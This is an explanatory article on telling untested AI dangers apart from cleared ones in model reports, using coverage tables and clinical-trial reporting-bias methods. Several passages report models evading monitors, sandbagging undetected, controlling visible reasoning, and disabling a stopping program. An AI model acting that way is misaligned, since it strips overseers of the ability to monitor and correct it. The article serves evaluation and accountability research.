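# Telling "not assessed" apart from "assessed and found safe" in AI risk reports

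## What AI risk reports contain and what a missing result can mean

In AI risk reports, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems describe the dangers they looked for in a model, the tests they ran and the results. These dangers are severe, such as help with making a biological weapon, break-ins to well-defended computer systems, or a model acting against the wishes of the people in charge of it. Governments, customers and outside researchers use the reports to judge whether a model is safe enough to release or use. If a report contains nothing about a danger, or only a remark that no sign of it turned up, these readers often cannot tell whether anyone looked for it. Similarly, a patient record with no entry under "allergies" may mean that the patient has none or that nobody asked.

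An October 2026 count by SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, covered 857 models that nine leading Chinese AI companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. China Economic Review (2026), which relays a Reuters story, reports in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* that the researchers found a published safety result they could match to a specific model for 31 releases, or 3.6%. Only nine of those results were available at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases. For the other 13, the company had apparently disclosed something about safety, but no result that a reader could match to a particular model.

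The count measures only what companies published, so it does not show that 813 models were released untested. The companies could have run tests privately, as China Economic Review notes. The count also gives every release the same weight. The nine companies have 857 models between them, an average of about 95 each, so many of these releases were presumably minor versions for which a developer may have thought earlier tests sufficient.

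### The documents

Readers most often see model reports, which companies call model cards or system cards. The developer writes the report, usually publishes it alongside a new model, and uses its test results to support claims about how risky the model is. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also publish test results in this form.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 is a typical case. The company published a short summary, *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026), and a much longer system card, which it later amended (OpenAI, 2026). On September 22 it added a note that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend), with results on the new versions in an appendix. On September 29 it added an appendix about "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. A gap on launch day may therefore be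 filled weeks later, so anyone who records a gap should also record the date of the version they read.

A developer's tests depend largely on its safety framework, a published policy that names certain dangers and sets out what the company will do if a model reaches them. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, took effect in July 2026. OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework.

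A safety framework relies on capability thresholds, the levels of a dangerous ability at which a company must put stronger safeguards in place. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, this means that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them, even in many well-defended systems, without step-by-step human direction. In response, OpenAI isolated the model more strictly inside the company, encrypted its stored copies and required it to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. OpenAI also announced in *Path to Astra*, an update from before the launch, that only a group of testers would at first be able to use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. Companies use such test results to decide who may use a model and for what, so a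 missing result may leave them without a basis for that decision.

A company-wide risk report covers more than one model. Anthropic published its first in February 2026 and expects to produce another every three to six months. Its system cards assess what each new model can do, while the risk report extends the analysis to the company's wider exposure to "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". The report bears on questions that extend beyond any single launch, such as whether a company's safeguards are keeping up with the models it runs. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, has had the power to request an external review of a risk report and to approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's log of changes to its policy. GovAI judges that these reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Readers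 therefore depend on the company both for the report's contents and for knowing what it left out.

Finally, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power, where an operator has to persuade a regulator before a plant starts up. An AI developer would write one for whoever has to approve a model's deployment. A model report can list results and leave the conclusion to the reader, but a safety case has to argue that the system is safe enough, so an untested danger leaves the argument incomplete.

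### One evaluation, from question to score

All of these documents draw on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. "Tested" can mean a great deal or very little, so it helps to follow one test from beginning to end. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Their checklist roughly follows the order in which a test is designed and carried out.

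The developer starts from a threat, such as the possibility that a model could guide someone with little training through laboratory work that normally takes an expert. The developer then decides which ability to measure, which result would "rule in" or "rule out" the concern, and which questions to use. OpenAI has used ProtocolQA, a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with a scoring method) about laboratory procedures, from the research organization FutureHouse. The original is multiple choice, but for its report on the o3 model, OpenAI rewrote the questions as open-ended ones to "make the evaluation harder and more realistic".

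That change may well have improved the test, but it also changed what a score means. A model that guesses blindly among four options gets about a quarter of the answers right, while blind guesses at an open-ended question almost always fail. Comparing scores on the two versions would therefore be misleading, and McCaslin and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot follow such modifications unless the developer documents them well. Open-ended answers also need a grader, which may be a human expert or another AI model, and the reader needs to know how the grading worked and how closely graders agreed.

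Then the developer runs the model. The result depends heavily on the exact version tested, the safeguards that were active, and the elicitation, meaning the effort testers made to bring out the model's full ability through prompting, tools, training or extra computing time. A model with safeguards switched on may refuse to answer and score close to zero on a task it could easily do, so some developers switch them off. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports that Astra's highest cybersecurity scores, including 100% on a test called ExploitBench, came from a model running without the public product's safeguards. Such scores are much stronger evidence of what the model can do than of what an ordinary user can get it to do.

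The last steps are to score the model and interpret the result. Suppose the model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and human experts average 45%. If the questions are a fair sample of the skill, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus ten percentage points, so the model's true level could be anywhere from 30% to 50%. The developer cannot claim on this evidence that the model falls short of the experts. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask for uncertainty measures and a human baseline, or an explanation of why a baseline would not make sense. They also ask developers to connect the score to an overall conclusion about risk and to mention any notable disagreement over that conclusion.

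Model reports often omit basic details of this kind, which makes a low score hard to interpret. The model may lack the ability, the testers may have made little effort to draw it out, or the safeguards may have blocked the answers. Even a report that fully meets the standard can still describe a weak test, because the standard covers how well a developer describes the test.

### What a missing result can mean

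If the report on a new model contains no result about whether the model can help with chemical weapons, the result could be missing for several quite different reasons.

A result may be missing because nobody thought of the danger. This is unlikely for chemical weapons, which appear in many safety frameworks, but it is a real possibility for newer or stranger risks, since developers mostly test for the dangers on their own lists. When a company analyzes only a few salient risks, as Anthropic does in its risk report, readers cannot tell whether its staff judged an omitted danger minor or never considered it.

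Another possibility is that the company knew about the danger but did not test for it, perhaps because it lacked time or money or expected the same result as last year. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which rates companies on their safety practices, faulted Anthropic for leaving a human uplift trial out of its latest round of risk assessment. Such a trial measures how much better people perform a task with a model's help than with ordinary tools such as internet search. A reader who remembered an earlier trial could easily assume that the company had repeated it.

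Outsiders are often too quick to conclude that a missing result means no test was done. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that leading Chinese companies do not test for dangerous capabilities before they deploy new models. It cites DeepSeek, which it says did "no documented safety testing whatsoever" before releasing its v3.2 model. The lack of documents is good evidence that DeepSeek published no tests, but weaker evidence that it ran none. Establishing that would take something more, such as an account from inside the company.

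The developer may also have tested a different model. Companies release models in families, with smaller, faster or more powerful variants, and do not always test each one. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it ran its biological tests on gpt-5-thinking and on a "pro" variant that uses more computing power in parallel. It tested the variant too because the extra computing power can raise scores and gpt-5-thinking was already close to a capability threshold. Without the second set of tests, readers would have had to guess how far the gpt-5-thinking results applied to the pro variant.

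In other cases the developer has a result but withholds it, sometimes for a good reason. Details of a test on chemical weapons, for example, might help someone build such a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave these details out of the report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and print a statement from that body in the report. Readers then at least know that a result exists and that someone outside the company has seen it. Developers can also withhold results for bad reasons. McCaslin and colleagues note that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market, which exposed many patients to a serious risk of heart disease.

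Publishers of results can also withhold the names of the models. If a testing institute tests several models and reports high risks without naming the models, a customer choosing between them cannot tell which ones to avoid.

The remaining possibility, which readers tend to assume, is that the developer tested for the danger and found nothing. This counts as a "negative result" only if the test could have detected the danger had it been present. OpenAI's summary for Astra shows why that is hard to judge from a single sentence. OpenAI writes that it has "not seen evidence" of steganographic reasoning, in which a model hides its real thinking inside ordinary-looking text. From this it infers that Astra's ability to evade monitoring may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI's statement comes with no explanation of how the researchers searched or how much hidden reasoning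 they would have been likely to miss, and the summary refers readers to fuller documents.

In the same passage, OpenAI reports that Astra controls its visible reasoning better than the previous model did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers pushed the model to evade their monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection. The value of "not seen evidence" therefore depends heavily on the search method, more so than it would for a model whose reasoning was easier to monitor. These findings do not show that Astra hides its reasoning in code.

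### Why the confusion matters

The most obvious harm comes when readers mistake an unexamined risk for a cleared one. A customer who finds no warning about a model may deploy it in a setting where the danger matters. Testing can reveal such dangers. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a Chinese AI-safety group tested the latest model from DeepSeek, one of the nine companies in the SemiAnalysis count, and found stronger safety controls than in earlier versions. The group also found that the model could still turn off a program designed to stop it, exploit blind spots in its monitoring and, in lengthy tasks, act on deceptive instructions. Mistaking an unexamined risk for a cleared one is especially serious with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because a developer often cannot reverse the release once others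 have copies.

Assuming that an unpublished test was never done can also cause harm. From outside, a company that tests carefully and publishes nothing looks the same as one that never tested. Future of Life Institute found major gaps in risk-assessment disclosure at xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. These ratings put useful pressure on companies to publish, but a gap in disclosure doesn't show how much testing a company has done privately. If careful private testing earns no credit, companies have less reason to pay for it. Customers and governments may also restrict a model that its developer has good grounds to consider safe. McCaslin and colleagues argue that thorough documentation helps outsiders avoid both too much and too little caution.

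Treating a missing result as bad news does not work well, because developers may leave models untested or not publish good results. In a hypothetical case, companies release 100 models, of which one in five has a certain dangerous ability. Developers test 50 of the models and find the ability in ten. They withhold all ten bad results and publish half of the 40 good ones. That leaves 80 models without a published result: 50 that nobody tested, 20 that passed, and ten that their developers know are dangerous. At the same rate of one in five, ten of the untested models are also dangerous. In total, 20 of the 80 models are dangerous, or 25%, compared with 20% of all models, so the reader learns very little from a missing result.

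If readers can find out which models nobody tested, they can set those 50 aside. Of the 30 remaining releases with no reported result, ten, or a third, are dangerous, so a missing result from a developer that certainly ran the test would be a serious warning. As long as readers cannot separate the two groups, a developer with a bad result can pass for one that never ran the test.

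## Listing what a report tested and what it left out

A developer chooses which tests go into its model report, so a reader looking for gaps needs a list of dangers from another source. The reader can then build a coverage table with a row for each danger and a column for each model the company has released, and enter any published evidence for each combination.

### Building the coverage table

The company's own safety framework is a good place to start, but the company decided what to leave out, so it helps to add dangers from a law or a public taxonomy.

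The report on a company's previous model is also useful because it shows what the company used to publish. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. They noticed that AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, had published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Someone who read only the 2025 disclosures would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

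Each model version needs its own column. For example, OpenAI's biological tests of gpt-5-thinking and the "pro" variant belong in separate columns, and any other version of GPT-5 needs its own evidence.

In each cell, the reader writes the name of the test, where the result appears and the date of the document. If the reader finds nothing, they leave the cell empty. They write "not tested" only if the developer, or someone else in a position to know, has said that no test took place.

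The Future of Life Institute's 2025 index lists much of this information for one model from each of eight companies, covering four dangers. The table below rearranges its entries for four of those models and puts biological and chemical weapons in separate rows. In the table, "scheming" means that a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend.

| Danger | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Llama 4 (Meta) | Grok 4 (xAI) | R1 (DeepSeek) |
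|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Virology tasks, evasion of DNA-order screening, biology benchmarks | Tests mentioned, no scope or methods | Three benchmarks | |
| Chemical weapons | No tests, internal or external | Tests mentioned, no scope or methods | One benchmark | |
| Cyberattacks | Hacking challenges, simulated networks | Threat modeling, capability challenges | Two benchmarks | |
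| Automated AI research | Software and AI research tasks | | | |
| Scheming and misalignment | Behavioral audits, outside replications | | Deception and persuasion benchmarks | |

Eight of the 20 cells are empty. In the institute's full table, 15 of 32 entries read "Not Mentioned", and 12 of those are for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

The wording matters in the chemical weapons row. DeepSeek's cell is empty because the institute found nothing to put in it. In Anthropic's cell, the institute reports that the company prioritized biological risks and that neither Anthropic nor outsiders tested for chemical ones. A reader who sees that entry can, for instance, ask Anthropic for a chemical test before relying on the model in a chemistry lab.

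In the original table, biological and chemical risks share a row, and Anthropic's entry is mostly a long list of biological tests. A reader who skims it could easily conclude that Anthropic had covered both. A row should be split if the evidence covers only one of its two dangers.

### How published audits treat silence

Several groups have examined many models in this way, and each had to decide what to record when a company published nothing.

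For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) read 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 183 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They took seven topics from an existing taxonomy, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. These topics differ from the dangers in most safety frameworks, but the method would work for either.

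The researchers scored each source from 0 to 3 on each topic. A 0 means they found no evaluation, and a 1 means a vague mention. A 2 means concrete results with little about the method, and a 3 means enough detail to understand the result properly. Only about 12% of the developers' reports covered the working conditions of data workers and content moderators at all.

Developers' reports averaged 0.72 and outside evaluations averaged 2.62. This comparison probably makes developers look somewhat worse than they are, because the researchers found outside evaluations by searching for studies of each topic. An outside study that ignored privacy would not turn up in the search for privacy studies, whereas a developer's report that ignored privacy got a 0.

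A 0 can also have different causes. One developer told the researchers that companies do not want to look bad on the environment, "so they just don't report anything". Another said that good evaluations do not yet exist for most of these topics.

Many of the same researchers later took a different approach in *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026). They built an online tool that gathers published test results into one database, covering 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. For each result, the tool lists missing details, such as how the testers prompted the model. The team did not give grades or set a pass mark because it wanted to make gaps visible without enforcing a standard.

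For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, the public record lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. In the 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers supplied none of the basic settings and the outsiders supplied about 17% of them. Some of these details may have been in the original documents but were lost when a leaderboard or an automated import copied the score. Readers also usually had nothing to check a score against, because 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party.

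Evaluation Cards are much less useful for finding tests that nobody published. Each card starts from an existing result, so a test without a result has no card. The database covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, which makes about 3.7 million possible pairs, and it has results for about 50,000 of them, or 1.4%. Most of the missing results don't matter, since nobody needs to run every benchmark on every minor model. A missing result matters only if there was a reason to expect a test, so the list of dangers has to come first.

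The Future of Life Institute writes "Not Mentioned" in its table when a company's documents don't mention an item. This is accurate because it describes the documents and leaves open what the company did. The table uses "None" only next to "Safety Framework Classification" for xAI's model, to mean that the model had no such classification. Because this entry is in a row about biological and chemical risk, a hurried reader could take it to mean that there was no risk.

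The institute also turns its findings into letter grades. According to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI now leads on risk assessment because it runs a broader set of evaluations and works with a range of external testers. The grade helps readers compare companies, but those who want to know whether OpenAI tested for a particular danger still have to check the individual entries.

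The Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 indicators, each worth one point, and a company gets no point for information it doesn't disclose. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which gives OpenAI's results on the index, the entry for the company's main sources of new human-made training data is "Not disclosed", with a score of 0. The average score on the index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, although the team changed many indicators between the two editions.

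Wan and colleagues award the point if a developer says it lacks a piece of information and names the party that has it. For example, a company that trains its model on rented computers may depend on the cloud provider for energy figures. They generally also award the point if a contract forbids disclosure and the company says so clearly.

This credit does not seem to extend to tests that a company chose not to run. To meet the indicator for risk evaluation, a developer must evaluate the model's risks before release and disclose them at release. A company that wrote "we did not test for this" would fail the first requirement. As the indicator is worded, the company would get no more credit than one that said nothing, even though its admission would be far more useful to readers.

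AI21 Labs shows how much the coding rule matters. In the 2025 study of social impacts, Reuel and colleagues gave the company an average of 1.0 on both sensitive content and financial costs, and 0 on the other five topics. Its overall average of 0.29 was the joint lowest among the 16 developers in their main comparison. A reader who sees only that number may conclude that AI21 Labs tests badly, but the researchers measured only what it published.

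The researchers could have reported the same missing information in other ways. If they had left the five empty topics blank and averaged the rest, AI21 Labs would have scored 1.0, more than three times its actual score, and readers would have had no hint that most of the topics were missing. If they had written "none" under bias, many readers would have thought that the company had looked for bias and found none.

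AI21 Labs' ranking also depends heavily on what an index measures. The company scored 66 out of 100 on the transparency index in 2025 and finished in the top three, because that index covers many subjects besides risk testing, from training data to terms of use. A high overall score on that index is weak evidence that a company tested for any particular danger.

Anyone who compiles a coverage table can avoid most of these problems by reporting scores separately from the number of empty cells. "An average of 1.0 on two topics, with nothing found on the other five" is longer than "0.29" but much harder to misread. SemiAnalysis did something similar when it counted how many Chinese models had any published result.

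### What the STREAM standard asks for

A filled cell may still contain very little information. The STREAM standard for chemical and biological tests, from McCaslin and colleagues, offers a way to check how much a reader can learn from an entry.

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

- Threat relevance: which danger the test concerns, and which results would raise or settle the concern.
- Test construction, grading and scoring: how many questions there were, who wrote the answers and how the grading worked.
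- Model elicitation: which version the developer tested, with which safeguards and elicitation methods.
- Model performance: the scores, their uncertainty and any results under other conditions.
- Baseline performance: how human experts did, or another point of comparison.
- Results interpretation: what the developer concluded and what would have changed its mind.

For most criteria, a report gets half a point for a stated minimum of information and a full point for more detail. Graders apply the first five groups of criteria to each test separately and the last group to the report as a whole. The information must be in the report itself. If human scores appear only in the paper that introduced a benchmark, the developer gets no credit for them.

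STREAM graders score the tests a report describes, not whether the developer should have run others. A company could therefore describe one biological test perfectly, never mention chemical weapons and still meet every criterion that applies. McCaslin and colleagues intended this limit, and they warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

When a company reports a test, several criteria require it to say what it did not do. If it did not repeat the test under different conditions, such as with fewer safeguards, it has to say so, and it earns full credit only if it gives a reason. If it used only some of a benchmark's questions, it has to state the full number and how it chose the ones it used. A reader can apply the same idea to whole tests and check whether the company says which ones it skipped and why.

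Reed, McCaslin and Righetti's *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025) compared the standard with three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers counted 23 criteria and looked for the best example of each in any of the reports. The best example was fully satisfactory for eight criteria and only partly satisfactory for another eight. For the other seven, they found no example that was even partly satisfactory. No report included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of which results would have overturned the developer's conclusion.

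Individual tests met fewer criteria than the combined results suggest. The best-documented test in the Gemini report at least partly met five of the 19 criteria that applied to it, and the best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23. Results also varied within a single report. In OpenAI's, a test about laboratory protocols at least partly met 11 of 20 criteria, but a set of questions about biological risk met only eight of 22.

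Missing details like these can change what a result appears to mean. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, so that comparison favors the model. Still, a reader of the original report could see that Gemini had improved without realizing that it already performed at about expert level.

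The o3 report includes a virology troubleshooting test that may have been too easy to show o3's improvement over its predecessor, o1. OpenAI used a format in which the model picks one correct answer, and both models scored 59%. SecureBio, the organization behind the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, in which they have to find all the correct answers. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

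Reed and colleagues chose these three reports partly because they were among the most detailed available. The researchers left out some other companies that had published no report on their main model, or too little to compare with the standard. That was sensible for a study of how companies describe their tests, but it means the count excludes the worst gaps. The three reports are also more than a year old, and the researchers had the impression that reporting had been getting more detailed.

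### Tests with safeguards on or off

The coverage table should have a separate entry for the partial gap left when a report includes only tests with the model's safeguards off, or only tests with them on.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), by Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organization FAR AI, found that most companies reported tests of their models either with safeguards or without them, but not both. It covered models from 2024 and early 2025, so its findings are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI had published both kinds of test for o1. Anthropic had reported tests on versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused requests, but not on how well the safeguards worked. For Gemini 1.5, Google had reported only tests with safeguards on. The paper found no safety evaluation of either kind for DeepSeek's R1.

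The researchers then ran a small experiment to show what each kind of test misses. They had no access to models without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough for the models to answer. They rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often the models complied.

| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
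|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Knowledge scores or compliance rates alone can mislead readers about how dangerous a model is. GPT-4o and o1 had similar knowledge scores, but GPT-4o was far more willing to help. Although o1 complied about as often as Gemini 1.5 Pro, it knew a good deal more chemistry, so anyone who got around its safeguards would probably have gained more from it.

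The simplest solution is to split each cell in two, one half for each kind of test, and leave a half empty if the company published nothing for it. If a report does not make clear whether the safeguards were on, the reader should record that too.

A model can score higher with its safeguards on than with them off. McCaslin and colleagues point out that this happened in two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests of o1. They suggest that the extra training that stops a model from refusing may also make it somewhat less capable. When both scores are available, the higher one is therefore the better guide to what the model can do.

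## Working out whether a missing result was never measured or was withheld

An empty cell in a coverage table can mean either that the developer skipped the test or that it withheld the result. Medical researchers faced the same uncertainty with clinical trials. A trial usually measures many outcomes, such as pain, survival and side effects, and its authors choose which to report in the journal article. Omitting outcomes because of their results is called selective outcome reporting. Readers can rarely detect this from the article alone, so researchers had to find another record of what each trial had measured.

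### How medical researchers found the missing results

One such record is the protocol, the plan researchers write before a trial starts. In *Empirical evidence for selective reporting of outcomes in randomized trials*, Chan and colleagues (2004) compared the protocols of 102 trials with the 122 journal articles that followed. Ethics committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg, Denmark, had approved the trials in 1994 and 1995. The researchers also surveyed the people who ran the trials, and identified 3,736 outcomes in all. In the average trial, the articles reported half of the benefit outcomes and 65% of the harm outcomes in too little detail to include in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several trials.

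Carelessness or a lack of space could explain gaps like these, so the researchers checked whether the gaps depended on the results. Statistically significant outcomes, meaning those that chance alone would rarely produce, had 2.4 times the odds of being fully reported as nonsignificant ones for benefits, and 4.7 times the odds for harms. If articles fully reported half of the nonsignificant outcomes, they would have fully reported about 71% of the significant benefits and 82% of the significant harms. The ratio for harms is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8 to 12. It also suggests that authors weren't only hiding bad news, since a significant harm is often bad news for the treatment. They may have dropped results they found dull.

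In 62% of the trials, at least one primary outcome (the main measure of whether a treatment works) was changed, added or dropped between the protocol and the article. Asking the researchers did not help much, because 42 of the 49 who answered the survey denied having any unreported outcomes, despite clear evidence that they had some.

Regulators' files are an even better record. A drug company that wants approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must report the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials, including those it never publishes. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of many such cases, describes how Erick Turner and colleagues used these files in 2008 to check 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. Of the 38 trials that the FDA considered successful, 37 appeared in journals. Of the other 36, which had failed or given questionable results,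 22 never appeared and 11 appeared in a form that made the drug look effective.

A doctor who read every published article would have seen 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently successful. The FDA judged 38 of 74 trials (51%) successful. The drugs' effect also looked 32% larger in the published articles than in the FDA's data.

Companies had produced this impression by leaving whole trials unpublished and by changing which outcomes an article emphasized. The second method is much harder to spot. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* covers 105 antidepressant trials, including the original 74. Nobody could have discovered from the articles alone that ten of these trials had been unsuccessful. They appeared successful because the articles left out unfavorable outcomes or swapped primary and secondary ones.

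Reporting has improved since then. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the exercise with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The share of unsuccessful trials that companies reported in line with the FDA's conclusions had risen from 11% to 47%. The published record could still mislead, however. For vilazodone, one of the four drugs, both successful trials appeared in journals and none of the five unsuccessful ones did.

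### What the journals said when researchers complained

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested whether journals would correct such problems when told about them. They checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a guideline that requires trial reports to give every outcome planned in advance and declare any changes. The team compared each article with the trial's protocol or, if they could find none from before the trial began, with the trial's entry in a public registry.

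Across 67 trials, the articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the planned secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes, an average of 5.4 per trial, without saying that these were new. The team wrote to the journals about 58 of the trials.

| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
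| *British Medical Journal* | 3 | 2 | 2 (online only) |
| *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) | 22 | 20 | 0 |

Editors at NEJM replied that "any interested reader" could compare the documents, which the COMPare team had found took between one and seven hours per trial. Editors at both NEJM and JAMA said they lacked the space to print every planned outcome, although both journals had printed unplanned ones. JAMA's editors added that inaccurate registry entries were more a matter for the people who ran the registries. The Lancet printed most of the letters, after an average delay of 150 days, but left the trials' authors to answer them.

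The COMPare team counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the article declared the change. This answers the objection from the editors of *Annals* that planning outcomes in advance is "not an altar at which to worship", because a plan can turn out to be wrong. The editors had a stronger complaint, which was that registry entries can be vague or out of date. Only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol from before the trial began, so the team had to rely on the registry for the rest.

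Comparing a plan with a report also takes expertise. In a dispute over one hepatitis C trial, NEJM's editors pointed to a result from the fourth week of treatment, but the planned outcome was a result from four weeks after treatment ended. Goldacre and colleagues made mistakes too, but they know of only two among the 756 discrepancies they recorded. They had put all their coding sheets online, which allowed others to find the errors.

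### The ORBIT classification

Often a reader has no plan to compare with the report. Researchers on the ORBIT (Outcome Reporting Bias In Trials) project developed a method for these cases that relies on the published report, expert judgment and knowledge of what similar trials usually measure. They published a version for benefits in 2010 and one for harms in 2014. *Outcome reporting bias in trials* (Kirkham, Altman and colleagues, 2018) explains both.

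The version for benefits has nine categories. "Risk of bias" here means the risk that leaving out unfavorable results has made the treatment look better than it is.

| Code | What the reader finds | Risk of bias |
|---|---|---|
| A | The authors analyzed the outcome but say only that the result was not significant | High |
| B | The authors analyzed the outcome but say only that the result was significant | None |
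| C | The authors analyzed the outcome but give too little data for a meta-analysis | Low |
| D | The authors analyzed the outcome but give no result | High |
| E | The authors clearly measured the outcome, and probably analyzed it and left it out because it was not significant | High |
| F | The authors clearly measured the outcome but probably did not analyze it | Low |
| G | The report does not mention the outcome, but the authors probably measured it, analyzed it and left it out because it was not significant | High |
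| H | The report does not mention the outcome, and the authors probably did not measure it | Low |
| I | The authors clearly did not measure the outcome | None |

In A, the meta-analysis is missing an unfavorable result, which makes the average of the remaining trials look too good. The missing result in B is favorable, so leaving it out doesn't make the treatment look better.

The hardest choice is between G and H, since the report doesn't mention the outcome in either case. One clue is whether the trial reported another outcome that relies on the same data. Kirkham and colleagues give the example of a review of topiramate, an epilepsy drug. All 11 trials in the review reported how many patients had at least 50% fewer seizures, but only six fully reported how many had no seizures at all. Both outcomes come from the same seizure counts, so the other five teams must have measured the second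 one too.

Such judgments can change a review's conclusions. After the researchers adjusted the topiramate review for missing results, the estimated risk of nausea and vomiting on the drug rose from 1.5 to 1.9 times the risk without it, and the difference became statistically significant. In the original ORBIT study, researchers suspected selective reporting in at least one trial in 96 of 283 reviews (34%). According to *Assessing the potential for outcome reporting bias in a review*, a tutorial on the method, almost a fifth of the significant results for the reviews' main outcomes would no longer have been significant after adjustment.

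### Classifying a missing AI result

Most tests in an AI risk report look for harm, so the harms version of ORBIT fits them better. The last column of the table below gives a rough AI equivalent, which is not part of ORBIT.

| Code | What the trial report contains | Risk of bias | Rough equivalent in a model report |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Only a statement that the groups did not differ significantly | High | "No significant risk", with no score |
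| P2 | Only a statement that the groups differed significantly | High | "Some increase in risk", with no score |
| P3 | Some data, but too little for a meta-analysis | Low | A score with no margin of error |
| Q | A clear sign that the authors measured the harm but did not compare the groups | None | A statement that the developer ran the test but compared the model with nothing |
| R1 | A clear sign that the authors measured the harm, but no result | High | The name of a test, with no result |
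| R2 | One figure for all groups together | High | One figure for a whole family of models |
| R3 | Results for some groups only | High | Results for only some of the versions tested |
| S1 | One total for all side effects, probably including this one | High | One average score across several dangers |
| S2 | No mention of harms, though the authors probably measured this one | High | No mention of the danger, though there are clues that the developer tested for it |
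| T1 | Full results for every other harm; this one probably never occurred | Low | A full list of the bad behaviors an audit found, without this one |
| T2 | No description of specific harms; this one probably never occurred | Low | A mention of an audit that probably found nothing, with no details |
| U | No mention of harms, and the authors probably did not measure this one | Low | No mention of the danger, and no clue that anyone tested for it |
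| V | A statement that the authors did not measure the harm | None | A statement that the developer did not run the test |

P2 carries a high risk, unlike B in the version for benefits, because a treatment looks better if its report mentions a harm without giving its size. T1 and T2 allow for an innocent explanation that applies mainly to harms: the researchers looked for a side effect, no patient had it, and they did not bother to list it.

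Some cells in the earlier coverage table are easy to classify. Meta mentioned biological and chemical tests of Llama 4 but gave no scope or methods, so if its documents contain no results either, those cells are R1. The Future of Life Institute reported that nobody had tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for help with chemical weapons, so that cell is a V, meaning there is no result to withhold. Because the danger hasn't been examined, a customer may have more reason to worry about a V than about some cells with a high risk of bias.

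Suppose a company releases a model and its report has no results on chemical weapons. A reader can start with the company's safety framework. If the framework only lists chemical weapons as a concern, that is weak evidence that the company tested for them and withheld the result. A commitment to test every new model for them before release is much stronger evidence, although the company may have broken the commitment or fallen behind on testing.

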